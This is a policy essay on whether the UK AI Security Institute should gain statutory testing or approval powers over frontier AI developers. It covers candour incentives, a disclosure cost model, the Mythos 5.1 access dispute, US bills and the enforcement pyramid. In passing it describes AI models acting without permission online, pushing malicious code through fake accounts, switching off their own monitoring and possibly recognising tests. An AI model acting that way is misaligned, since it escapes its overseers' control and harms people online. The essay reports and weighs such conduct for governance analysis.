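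Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, and his principles for it include independent verification of how companies develop AI. Verification would mean letting outsiders check a company's work while it was still building its model, which is much more than the companies agreed to at Bletchley.

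## The view that approval powers would cost candour and early access

Anyone checking a company's work on an unfinished model would depend on what its staff chose to explain, because much of what they know at that stage is not yet written down. Some people who want closer oversight of AI therefore oppose giving the UK institute power over the companies it tests. They expect developers to be less open with a body that can stop a launch.

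### The Tony Blair Institute's argument

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) made this case while the new Labour government was drafting an AI bill. According to press reports, the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the UK institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The paper called both changes steps in the right direction but argued against making the UK institute a regulator, because that would "threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body".

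The paper likens the UK institute to NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which are respected for their technical expertise and do not regulate. It recommends limited political control, partly to preserve "a continued collaborative and productive relationship with industry". It states that a regulatory role would undermine this trusted position but does not explain how. A footnote cites a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, on protecting NIST's integrity when governments regulate AI.

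Trust could matter in two ways. Developers have to trust the institute before they will show it unfinished work, and everyone else has to trust its measurements. A power of approval might damage confidence in the measurements even if developers stayed open, because people could suspect officials of adjusting test results to justify a decision. Only a loss of developers' trust would reduce candour. The reference to industry suggests that the paper was referring at least partly to developers' trust.

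The paper observes that companies often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them, so it still favours giving the government ways to intervene, even if the government rarely uses them. The UK institute would report publicly on compliance, and another body would impose penalties.

One of the six authors had been a senior adviser to the technology secretary. The contributors they consulted included Jack Clark of Anthropic and the public policy directors of Microsoft and Meta. According to an editor's note, contributing did not mean endorsing every point, so it is unclear whether those companies shared the warning about regulators.

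### What developers and officials have said

Two years later, MPs invited the companies themselves to a hearing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions for the session on 13 October, including whether the law should require safety testing before release and whether firms would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, such as deceptive behaviour by a model or signs that human control was failing. Each company sent a policy executive, according to the witness list in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Google DeepMind's was Owen Larter, who had contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's paper while at Microsoft.

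The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), published the next day, quotes the chair, Liam Byrne, but not the executives' answers. Byrne said he had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". His description is hard to reconcile with a united industry warning that enforcement would end cooperation. OpenAI had already called for mandatory testing in the United States.

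Voluntary schemes have supporters elsewhere too. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the September accord between Trump and the companies as in many ways a positive step. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, told R&D World (2026) that voluntary agreements were needed "to make sure you can at least measure what's happening". Koser argues that some measurement is better than none, not that compulsion would make developers hide things.

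British officials usually defend their close relationship with developers by pointing to its results. In AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson says that the UK institute works closely with companies, including Anthropic, and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute that same month, September 2026. The institute had no enforcement powers, so lacking them was not enough to secure access.

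Ministers have not ruled out new powers. When an MP asked about mandatory testing in mid-2025, the government replied that it would bring forward AI legislation, according to Parallel Parliament. When a peer asked that October whether the UK institute would gain binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra pointed instead to existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In September 2026, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

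Three weeks later, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. Although he was the minister responsible for an institute without powers, he compared the present to 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them.

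In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. Some come from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an independent AI regulator and gives the institute a role in its plan. The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also want statutory powers, but they credit voluntary cooperation with enabling the institute's "invaluable work" and want the government to protect and strengthen it. The disagreement is largely about how much of that cooperation would survive statutory powers.

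### How approval could make developers less open

An invented case shows how a power of approval could have this effect. Six weeks before a planned launch, a developer's engineers notice that in three of 5,000 practice runs, their new model switched off the software that was recording its actions. They can't reproduce the behaviour, and the cause could be a bug in the test or something in the model.

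Under Britain's present arrangement, a developer that notices worrying behaviour in a model before launch can call the UK institute. Its evaluators may have seen something similar in another company's model and can help design a test that provokes the behaviour more often. The institute cannot delay the launch, so the developer risks little by calling.

If the launch needed the institute's approval, the same call would give the institute possible grounds for refusal. Even an official who was not hostile to the developer would have good reason to ask for another month of tests. If she approved the model and it later did harm, there would be a record that she had known about the three runs, whereas a delay would mostly hurt the developer. She would have especially good reason to ask for more time when nobody could explain the results, which is also when outside help is most useful.

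The developer's lawyers would then want to screen what its engineers tell the institute, and might read every message and join every call. An engineer who would once have said that something bothered her, without knowing why, might send a paragraph approved by the lawyers a week later, or nothing at all. If officials could demand internal messages, lawyers might also advise staff not to put speculation in writing, even to each other, and a colleague who could have explained the three runs might never hear about them.

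The developer would also have reason to submit a finished model instead of an early one. Early versions have faults that their developers expect to fix, as did the version of o1 that the two institutes tested in 2024. Showing such a version to a tester without approval powers can be useful because there is still time to change the training. If the tester can also withhold approval, showing it an early version would put faults on record that the final model may not have. An approval law could therefore guarantee the institute access to every model but delay that access past the months when its advice could change the most.

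Finally, the developer might *supply only what the rule lists* and keep proof of delivery. The list would reflect the dangers officials knew about when they wrote it, so a rule drafted with biological weapons and hacking in mind might not cover a model that switches off its own monitoring.

Approval powers would also change what a developer wants from the tests. A low score on a hacking test would make approval easier. If engineers noticed that faulty test software was lowering the model's score, they would have a reason not to report it, because fixing the fault could delay their company's launch.

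Careful drafting could weaken some of these effects. If the law allowed refusal only on published grounds, such as a score above a stated threshold, three unexplained runs would not be enough to block a launch. A safe harbour would offer only limited protection, because officials can promise not to fine a company for a problem it reported, but they can hardly promise to ignore that problem when deciding whether the model is safe to release.

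An institute that could only compel access could not block a launch over an awkward finding, but compulsion could still lead the company to involve its lawyers and hand over only what the rule requires.

### What a law can and cannot easily compel

A law works best for obtaining things that already exist, such as a model, internal documents and test logs. An inspector can usually tell if something is missing, because a model that later goes on sale must have existed beforehand, and gaps in a series of logs are visible.

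It is much harder to compel an engineer to share a hunch. To punish her for withholding one, a court would have to establish that she had it, that it was serious enough to report and that she withheld it deliberately. A statute can require her to attend an interview and answer truthfully, but the interviewer has to know what to ask. Early worries are also hard to compel, because people often have them before they can say clearly what is wrong.

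Rules can only partly compel developers to explain their models. A rule can require a written account of how a model's safeguards work, but the developer can comply with a long, accurate document that omits the information testers need.

In the hypothetical case, a law could require the developer to hand over the model and the logs of all 5,000 runs. A good team might find the three odd runs in those logs. But the logs would not include the engineer's suspicion about what caused them, and without it the team could spend its few weeks on the wrong tests.

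Governments have some ways of getting such knowledge. The MPs' committee lists weak protection for whistleblowers among its ten gaps, and the Tony Blair Institute includes protected whistleblowing among the options for making companies more accountable. Such protection would help when an employee is worried enough to go outside the company, but most early doubts are too slight for that. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Burnham told MPs that independent experts could check how developers manage risks, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". An expert working alongside the engineers would hear things that are never written down, but the engineers might speak less freely if the expert's notes could stop the launch.

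### A simple model of the decision to disclose

The argument can be made more precise by comparing what a developer gains and loses by disclosing a finding. Five quantities matter:

- *h* is the value to the developer of the institute's help.
- *q* is the chance that someone catches the developer if it conceals the finding.
- *F* is the penalty if that happens.
- *p* is the chance that disclosure delays the release.
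- *D* is the cost of a delay.

A developer that discloses gains *h* and faces an expected delay cost of *pD*, so its net result is *h − pD*. One that conceals gets no help and faces an expected penalty of *qF*. Disclosure is the better choice when *h − pD* is greater than *−qF*, or

*h + qF > pD*.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the institute's help is worth $5 million to the developer and a delay would cost it $100 million. While the institute has no power over the launch, disclosure has a 2% chance of causing a delay, because a minister might still press the company to wait. The expected cost of delay is then $2 million, which is less than the help is worth, so the developer discloses even if nobody could catch it hiding the finding.

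If a power of approval raises the chance of delay to 20%, the expected cost rises to $20 million, and the developer stays silent unless the expected penalty for concealment, *qF*, exceeds $15 million. The fine needed depends heavily on how easily someone could detect the concealment.

| Chance of catching concealment | Fine needed if concealment avoids any delay | Fine needed if being caught also risks the delay |
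|---|---|---|
| 50% | over $30 million | over $10 million |
| 10% | over $150 million | over $130 million |
| 1% | over $1.5 billion | over $1.48 billion |

The last column assumes that the institute may find the problem itself and delay the release anyway. Concealment then has an expected cost of *q(F + pD)*, and the developer discloses when *h + qF > (1 − q)pD*. At a 50% chance of detection, this added risk of delay cuts the necessary fine by two thirds. At 1% it makes almost no difference. Skilled testers can therefore do a lot to keep developers honest about flaws that testing would probably expose, but very little to get them to disclose a private suspicion.

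A missing test log might belong in the top row of the table, and an engineer's hunch in the bottom row. The fear of losing candour is thus strongest for information whose concealment is hard to detect, which is largely the same information that a law cannot easily compel. A legislature could set a fine of $1.5 billion, but courts would probably hesitate to impose it for withholding a worry that nobody wrote down. In its paper, the Tony Blair Institute doubts that fines have much effect on companies' behaviour in any case.

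#### How realistic the figures are

Delays now hurt developers more because models go out of date faster. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At that pace, a 30-day wait would take up about three fifths of the time before the developer's next model. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the two Anthropic models the US government forced offline in June were unavailable for 18 days.

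The same pace gives developers a reason to be honest. A company that needs approval every seven weeks needs the approving body to trust it, because officials who catch it concealing one flaw may examine its next several models more slowly. The loss from that delay belongs in *F* along with any fine, and it could be larger than the fine.

The effect of a new power also depends on how much influence officials already have over launches. In Britain the institute cannot delay a launch, so binding approval could raise *p* sharply. In the United States, officials had already persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. With the figures above, a developer stops volunteering findings once the chance of delay passes 5%, unless it fears a penalty for concealment. An American developer that puts the present risk above that level may already be withholding findings. A statute with clear grounds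 for refusal and a penalty for concealment might make it more open.

Developers would have less reason to withhold information from the UK institute because Britain has a weaker position in the market. The Tony Blair Institute's paper notes that the UK would struggle to block a release worldwide without international coordination. If a British refusal closed only the British market, the cost of delay might be $10 million instead of $100 million. A 20% chance of delay would then cost the developer an expected $2 million, so the developer would still disclose in return for help worth $5 million. The expected cost would rise if the UK institute passed the finding to Washington, where officials could hold up a much larger launch.

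Other powers would affect developers' incentives differently. A duty to report penalises concealment and adds little risk of delay, so it should encourage disclosure, at least of findings that someone could later prove the company had. A power to halt a model after launch may give developers a reason to avoid raising alarms, but it may also make a hidden flaw more damaging to them if it surfaces once customers depend on the product.

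The formula treats a company as a single decision-maker that weighs gains against losses. Real developers employ people who want to prevent harm and people who want to meet a launch date, and they have reasons to cooperate beyond free expert help. The formula can show which facts the argument depends on, but the figures would have to come from experience. No AI institute with a power of approval has yet provided such figures, though older industries offer comparisons.

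### Whether candour matters if the institute cannot act

The main reply to this view is that being candid with a body that has no power may change very little. In a House of Lords exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer said that the UK institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their public launch, including some that could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said that Anthropic released the model regardless, and that the institute therefore needed a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

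The Ada Lovelace Institute calls this kind of arrangement "testing without teeth". Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* calls for mandatory testing before deployment and complains that Britain has stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models. On this argument, developers are open with the institute because it has no power to do anything they would object to, and a developer can share an alarming result and still launch on schedule, which informs the state but makes no one safer.

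Defenders of the present arrangement can answer that a finding may be useful even if it doesn't stop a launch, because the developer can still fix its safeguards and others can prepare. In December, officials benefited from the cryptographic warning from OpenAI and Anthropic without having to block a model.

In the peer's example, the question put to the minister does not show what Anthropic did between receiving the findings and releasing the models. If it repaired the most dangerous weaknesses, the institute's work reduced the harm even though the launch went ahead, but if it repaired none, the critics are right about that case.

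A veto would help an institute block a dangerous model, but if the institute lost early access and saw models only in their final form, it could do less to help make them safer.

The answer is weakest when a developer understands a serious problem, disagrees with the institute about how much it matters and intends to launch anyway. Sharing the finding then achieves little unless someone can act on it, which is what an approval power is for. Such a developer already has reason to hide the problem, since disclosure could bring bad publicity or pressure from ministers, so the institute might lose little candour by gaining the power. The power would still be of limited use if the institute's own tests could not find the problem.

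## The view that access resting on goodwill is too easily lost

An approval power can deprive an institute of early access only if that access is otherwise reliable, and people who favour statutory powers doubt that it is. In their view, a government that forgoes enforcement powers to keep developers cooperating gives up a safeguard to protect an arrangement that any developer can end.

### Who makes the case

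The Ada Lovelace Institute argued this most directly. In May 2024, soon after reports that developers had kept models from British testers, it called the voluntary agreements "fraying". It wanted laws that would let the UK's AI institute and other regulators demand models, training data and documentation, and block a release. It compared this with medicines, where companies help design the standards but a regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale. It concluded that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". It also warned that safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, which might require a levy on developers. By August 2025 it was proposing five tests for the government's planned AI bill, including one on regulators' powers to intervene, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says*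 (2025).

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the UK institute into the regulator. A developer would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 computing operations. Large data centres and companies building applications on a licensed model would each need their own type of licence. A board could order a model to be shut down. ControlAI's main concern is human extinction. It mentions the weakness of goodwill only briefly, complaining that companies' commitments remain voluntary although ministers had said they would make them mandatory.

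Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar position from a different concern. At a hearing in February 2026, committee member Baroness Chakrabarti put it to Narayan that Britain had no system for approving AI in advance like the one it has for medicines. According to the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he replied that the UK institute assessed models before release and that regulators enforced the law afterwards. He called this "an appropriate starting position".

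In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights noted that developers deal voluntarily with the UK institute, which "has no statutory power". The committee recommended a new oversight body and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. That category might include software that singles out workers for discipline but not a frontier model that is good at hacking. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government had made no commitments by its deadline for replying.

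The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had also proposed a private member's bill that ControlAI drafted, so the two calls for a regulator are not entirely independent. However, his committee includes members of several parties.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a narrower criticism, about the American scheme under Executive Order 14409. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. The article proposes adding federally funded research centres as independent assessors and publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners. These changes could improve the testing of models that developers hand over, but developers could still decline to hand them over. The article supports outside checks, but it does not show that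 access is easily lost.

The case combines four claims: a developer can withdraw access at any time, a developer with something to hide need not take part, the developer decides when and on what terms testers see a model, and an institute afraid of losing access may soften its findings. The evidence is uneven, and the most striking part dates from September 2026.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

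The government still sounded confident about access that summer. On 8 July Narayan told Parliament that the institute was already receiving recent core frontier models before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

Less than eight weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences with relaxed safeguards. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that only approved partners could use it. American vetting organisations had received the model, but the UK institute had not. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations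 could have the model, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Stan quotes the official as saying that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", because the developers were American.

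Politico based its report on that official and one other person, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, so there is good evidence that the White House made the request.

There is also good evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to the model. The Cabinet Office's statement at the time, which Jones quotes, contained no complaint.

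It is less certain that the request caused the withholding. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, and the company declined to comment. American pressure is still the most likely explanation, because the official described a standing policy and Anthropic's announcement tied wider access to talks with the US government. The UK institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out, but this is consistent with American pressure, because the White House wanted American testers to go first and they may already have finished with Astra.

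It is also unclear whether the institute had access to the three models launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked them to the request, but neither company confirmed that it had withheld them.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access. OpenAI, Anthropic and the president's representatives did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so the evidence for the reversal is one newspaper's report.

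### Which of the four claims have evidence

#### Withdrawal

The episode shows that access can disappear without warning and without anyone breaking a law. If the Telegraph was right, access can also return without a statute. The interruption lasted about six weeks, nearly as long as the roughly seven weeks a leading developer takes to replace its models. An institute that received Mythos 5.1 in mid-October would have been testing a model some customers had used since the start of September.

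However, the institute appears to have lost access because a third party objected. The claim is usually about a developer that no longer wants to work with its testers, and there is no sign that this was true of Anthropic. Google's failure to share Gemini 2.5 Pro before its 2025 release is better evidence that a developer can skip a test for its own reasons, although it is a single case and Google never fully explained it.

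#### Developers with something to hide

When testing is voluntary, the developers who take part are likely to be those who expect to do well, a problem economists call adverse selection. An institute could then test a dozen models, find their risks manageable and still miss a dangerous model whose developer did not take part.

In theory, competition could solve this. Suppose every customer knows about a free and trustworthy safety test. The developer with the safest model takes it and publicises the result. The developer with the second safest model then has to take it too, because customers would otherwise assume its model is among the worst. The same reasoning applies to each developer in turn, until only the most dangerous model remains untested and customers can infer that it is the least safe.

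This process depends on results being published and on a model's absence from them looking suspicious. The UK institute does not certify models, keeps some findings secret and may test a model without the public knowing. Mythos 5.1 made absence even less informative, because its own absence was probably due to American policy rather than anything about the model.

There is no direct evidence that any developer has avoided the institute to hide a dangerous model, and such evidence would be hard to obtain. The government said in May that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment. That is evidence against any company having avoided the institute altogether, but it is weaker evidence about individual models, since a company that takes part can still choose which ones to show.

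#### Control over timing and terms

In the joint tests of 2024, testers had limited time with each model, and the version of o1 they received lacked some of its final safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that testers could usually only send prompts to a model through an interface, without seeing its training data.

It also described a "bait-and-switch" risk. Small changes to a product can override its safety features or alter its behaviour unpredictably, so tests on one version may reveal little about the version released to the public. A developer could cause this without intending to deceive anyone, just by making ordinary improvements in the last weeks before a launch.

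A dispute in December 2026 shows that a developer can control information as well as models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, had written a report on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the published version was redacted. Byrne asked for the full text, but Anthropic refused, arguing that publication could help its competitors. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, then asked to see it in confidence by 11 December. His committee is not an AI institute, and a company might trust professional testers with secrets it would keep from politicians. But Anthropic decided what an outside body could see on a subject the company itself considers serious.

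#### Softened findings

The worry that an institute will soften its findings to keep access is understandable, because an institute that studies models from a handful of companies loses a large part of its work if one of them leaves. A researcher drafting a harsh report on one company's model may also know that the company is due to supply another next month.

The UK institute's published findings point the other way, since an institute anxious to please Anthropic could have kept quiet. On 28 July 2026 it reported finding ten instances of models acting on the live internet without permission in 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions involved, according to Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in October the institute and Anthropic disagreed about why newer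 models had behaved better, the possible explanations being that training had improved or, less comfortingly, that the models had recognised they were being tested.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without the institute five weeks after the July report. No source connects the two events, and the American policy better explains the institute's absence. Future testers might still take it as a warning.

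Published reports cannot settle whether the institute holds back to keep developers' goodwill, because they omit deleted sentences and studies that were never proposed. The Cabinet Office's friendly statement about Anthropic suggests that officials avoid public quarrels with developers, but it came from a press office and was not a test result. A legal right of access to models would give the institute less reason for caution, though some would remain because testers would still want help from the developer's engineers.

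### Whether a British statute would have helped

Parliament could have given the institute a right to test frontier models before September. Whether that right would have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1 depends on what it applied to.

The simplest law would forbid a company to sell a model in Britain until the institute had tested it. This would have had no effect in September, because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and so would already have complied. The law would have started to matter when Anthropic wanted to supply a British bank or hospital.

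ControlAI's licences have a similar gap. A British training licence could not easily bind a company training a model in the United States, and the licence for data centres would not cover a model running on American servers. The licence for applications could cover British companies building on the model, but only once they had access to it. British law could most easily reach Google DeepMind, which is based in London, so a statute might weigh most heavily on a company that did not feature in the September dispute.

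#### What access to the British market is worth

The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that Britain could make access a condition of operating in "a market of nearly 70 million people". Developers would rather not lose those customers, but the pressure this puts on them depends on the choices a law leaves them.

As an invented example, suppose a new model earns $50 million a week worldwide, including $2 million from Britain, and British law requires four weeks of testing before a sale. Delaying the launch worldwide would cost the developer $200 million, while delaying it only in Britain would cost $8 million. The developer would probably launch everywhere else on schedule and let British customers wait.

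The institute would then be testing the model before its release in Britain but after its release elsewhere. British users would gain some protection, but much of the benefit of early testing would be lost, because criminals abroad might already be using the model against British targets. If the developer had published the weights, people in Britain could download them despite the delay.

A better law for securing early access would impose no waiting period. It could require a developer that does business in Britain to give the institute a model as soon as any other government or outside tester gets it. Compliance would cause little delay, and a developer that refused would risk losing its British sales. In the example, those sales come to $14 million if a model stays current for seven weeks. Parliament could increase the pressure by adding fines based on worldwide revenue or by barring the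 company's other products too.

Under such a law, Anthropic might have had to give the institute a copy of Mythos 5.1 once the American vetting organisations had theirs, even though it was not selling the model in Britain. The obligation would come from its other business in the country. Because the company has staff and customers there, a court could fine it for refusing.

Developers can also put pressure on Britain. If one did not release its models there, British companies would have to compete with foreign rivals that had better tools, and British hospitals and banks might lose help in defending their networks. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee, citing recent American restrictions, had warned in July that foreign powers could cut off key technologies. A minister who threatened to exclude a leading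 model would have to convince its developer that Britain could manage without it.

Several countries acting together would have a stronger position, because a developer could not delay release in all of them. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested coordinating with the United States and the European Union. More than two years later, the US government asked American companies to keep models from British testers.

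#### Conflicting orders from two governments

American export controls create a harder problem. On 12 June 2026 Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person or to any entity outside the United States, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the directive applied to foreigners wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. British testers would therefore have been barred even if they had travelled to the United States.

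If a British statute had required access to those models at the time, Anthropic would have had to break either British or American law. It would almost certainly have obeyed the United States, where it has its headquarters and most of its business. RUSI reports that Anthropic responded to the June directive by suspending access for all customers, to avoid the difficulty of working out who was allowed to use the models. A company facing conflicting demands from two governments might similarly find it simplest to leave the smaller market.

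In September, however, the White House made a request, and no public report mentions a legal order. Without a British statute, a developer that ignored the request would have been choosing to favour foreign testers over its own government. A statute could have helped the companies to resist by letting them reply that British law left them no choice. Washington would then have had to drop the matter or issue a formal order against the testers of a close ally, which would have been more visible and easier to challenge than a request.

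The administration had used export controls on Anthropic three months before, so it might well have issued that order. A statute would therefore have discouraged American interference without ruling it out. The Tony Blair Institute had warned in 2024 that geopolitics would make British rules harder to enforce.

An agreement between the two governments could deal with the cause more directly by letting British testers receive a model at the same time as American ones, under the same security rules. American officials would have some reason to accept, because British findings could help them protect their own systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued in July that shutting out foreign safety institutes "weakens the evidence base and trusted cooperation" needed in a shared crisis. But such an agreement would itself rest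 on goodwill between governments, and a friendly government changed its policy quickly in September.

### American proposals for mandatory testing

The United States has the jurisdiction that Britain lacks, and in September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed using it when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced models to take part, handing over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

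The bill would mainly compel access. A developer would have to submit its model before release, but the model would not initially have to pass. This deals with the complaints about withdrawal and about companies that stay away, and it avoids much of the conflict over candour that a power to refuse approval would cause. A developer earning $50 million a week from a model would lose $7 million of that to the minimum fine, so it could treat the fine as a cost of doing business unless the penalty rose or a court stopped the release.

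The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill of July 2026 on emergency shutdowns, would not guarantee testers access to a model beforehand. Callahan reported that its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, were trying to move it through the House Homeland Security Committee in August and wanted it passed that year. They drew on the UK institute's July findings about Mythos 5. Voluntary access to a developer's models thus produced evidence for a bill that would bind developers, and companies deciding how much to show testers have probably noticed this.

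Congress has not enacted either bill or the Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Meanwhile, the administration has begun to ask more of developers. According to The Straits Times, its AI task force said on 9 October that they must report security incidents involving their models.

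An American testing law would secure access for American testers only. It could strengthen the policy behind the September request by giving officials a legal right to see each model first and a reason to keep others waiting until they had finished. The UK institute would benefit only if the law also allowed developers or the American testers to share the models with allies.

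## The view that testers and enforcers should be separate bodies

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would place compulsory testing at the Department of Energy, so the US institute could keep its voluntary agreements with developers. Some people in Britain want that kind of division on principle. They think the state needs legal powers over frontier developers, but a body other than the UK institute should hold them. An engineer could then call the institute about an odd test result without talking to the official who could stop her company's launch.

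The Tony Blair Institute put forward an early version of this view when it argued against turning the UK institute into a regulator, and later proposals have suggested other bodies that could do the enforcing. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an oversight body to regulate the entire AI supply chain. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* describes a call for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when a model does harm. Either body could work alongside the institute without replacing it. ControlAI, by contrast, wants the institute itself to be the regulator.

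### Ways to divide the work

In the simplest design, the institute tests models and sends its reports to a regulator, which decides how to respond. The regulator gets expert evidence without building a laboratory, and the scientists do not have to declare a model safe, which the UK institute has always refused to do. This would also answer Ritchie's complaint that the institute can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot make it do so. However, developers would know that anything they told the institute might be reported to the regulator.

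A second design limits what testers may pass on to enforcers. The best-known working example is the American aviation reporting system, in which NASA receives confidential reports and a different agency enforces the rules. Britain has a smaller example in a 2023 memorandum between its data protection regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on hacking. The NCSC promised not to pass on what a hacked organisation told it in confidence unless the organisation agreed. The regulator promised that, when setting penalties, it would give organisations credit for working with the NCSC.

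Three peers wanted to explore a stronger barrier for ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data until the victim pays. Their amendment, in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, would make the government consult on letting organisations report such attacks confidentially, without triggering an investigation, enforcement or legal liability. A ransomware victim is in much the same position as a developer with a faulty model, because an early report helps everyone else but may bring the reporter a fine.

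The same peers also proposed a review of information sharing and analysis centres, where companies in one industry exchange warnings about threats. The review would consider whether the centres should be able to investigate their members, give them binding instructions and expel them. The peers were therefore willing to consider adding penalties to one channel for frank reporting, even though they wanted to protect another. A body that hears a lot about companies' problems is an obvious place to put enforcement powers, so an AI institute that began without them might later be given them.

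Parliament could also require developers to give testers access to their models without making launches depend on the testers' approval. If a court or another regulator punished refusals, the testers would not have to prosecute the companies whose engineers they relied on. Developers would keep most of their incentive to be candid, but a serious finding would still have no legal effect on the launch.

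Finally, the state could have strong powers but use them only when cooperation failed. This idea has the longest history in regulatory theory.

### The enforcement pyramid

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite drew a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base because the regulator uses it most. Above it come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the base, moves up a step when a company refuses to cooperate, and comes back down when the company changes its behaviour.

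Ayres and Braithwaite claimed that persuasion works best when it is backed by sanctions. A company that knows refusal will lead to harsher measures has a reason to settle matters by talking, so a regulator that holds a severe sanction as a last resort may rarely need to use it. They thought that punishing companies from the start would make well-meaning ones resentful, while relying on persuasion alone would let cynical ones exploit the regulator.

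The pyramid describes the order in which a regulator uses its powers in a single dispute, unlike the ladder, which ranks the powers a legislature can grant, from a request to a halt power. Suppose a developer declined to give the UK institute a new model. The institute would first ask again and try to resolve the company's concerns. If that failed, a regulator could issue a formal demand, then impose a daily fine, then ban sales of the model in Britain.

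Sanctions short of a shutdown matter a great deal. A minister who could only shut a model down would hesitate to do so over a late delivery to testers, because hospitals and banks might depend on the model, and the developer would know this. Alex Sobel's proposed addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, reproduced in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would allow regulations to give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems that they use, in an emergency. Those powers might help in a disaster, but for the same reason they would not secure testers' access to a model.

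An enforcement pyramid for frontier AI would also need steps that take days rather than weeks. If each of four steps took 30 days, a dispute could last four months, and at the pace of early 2026 a leading developer would release two more models in that time.

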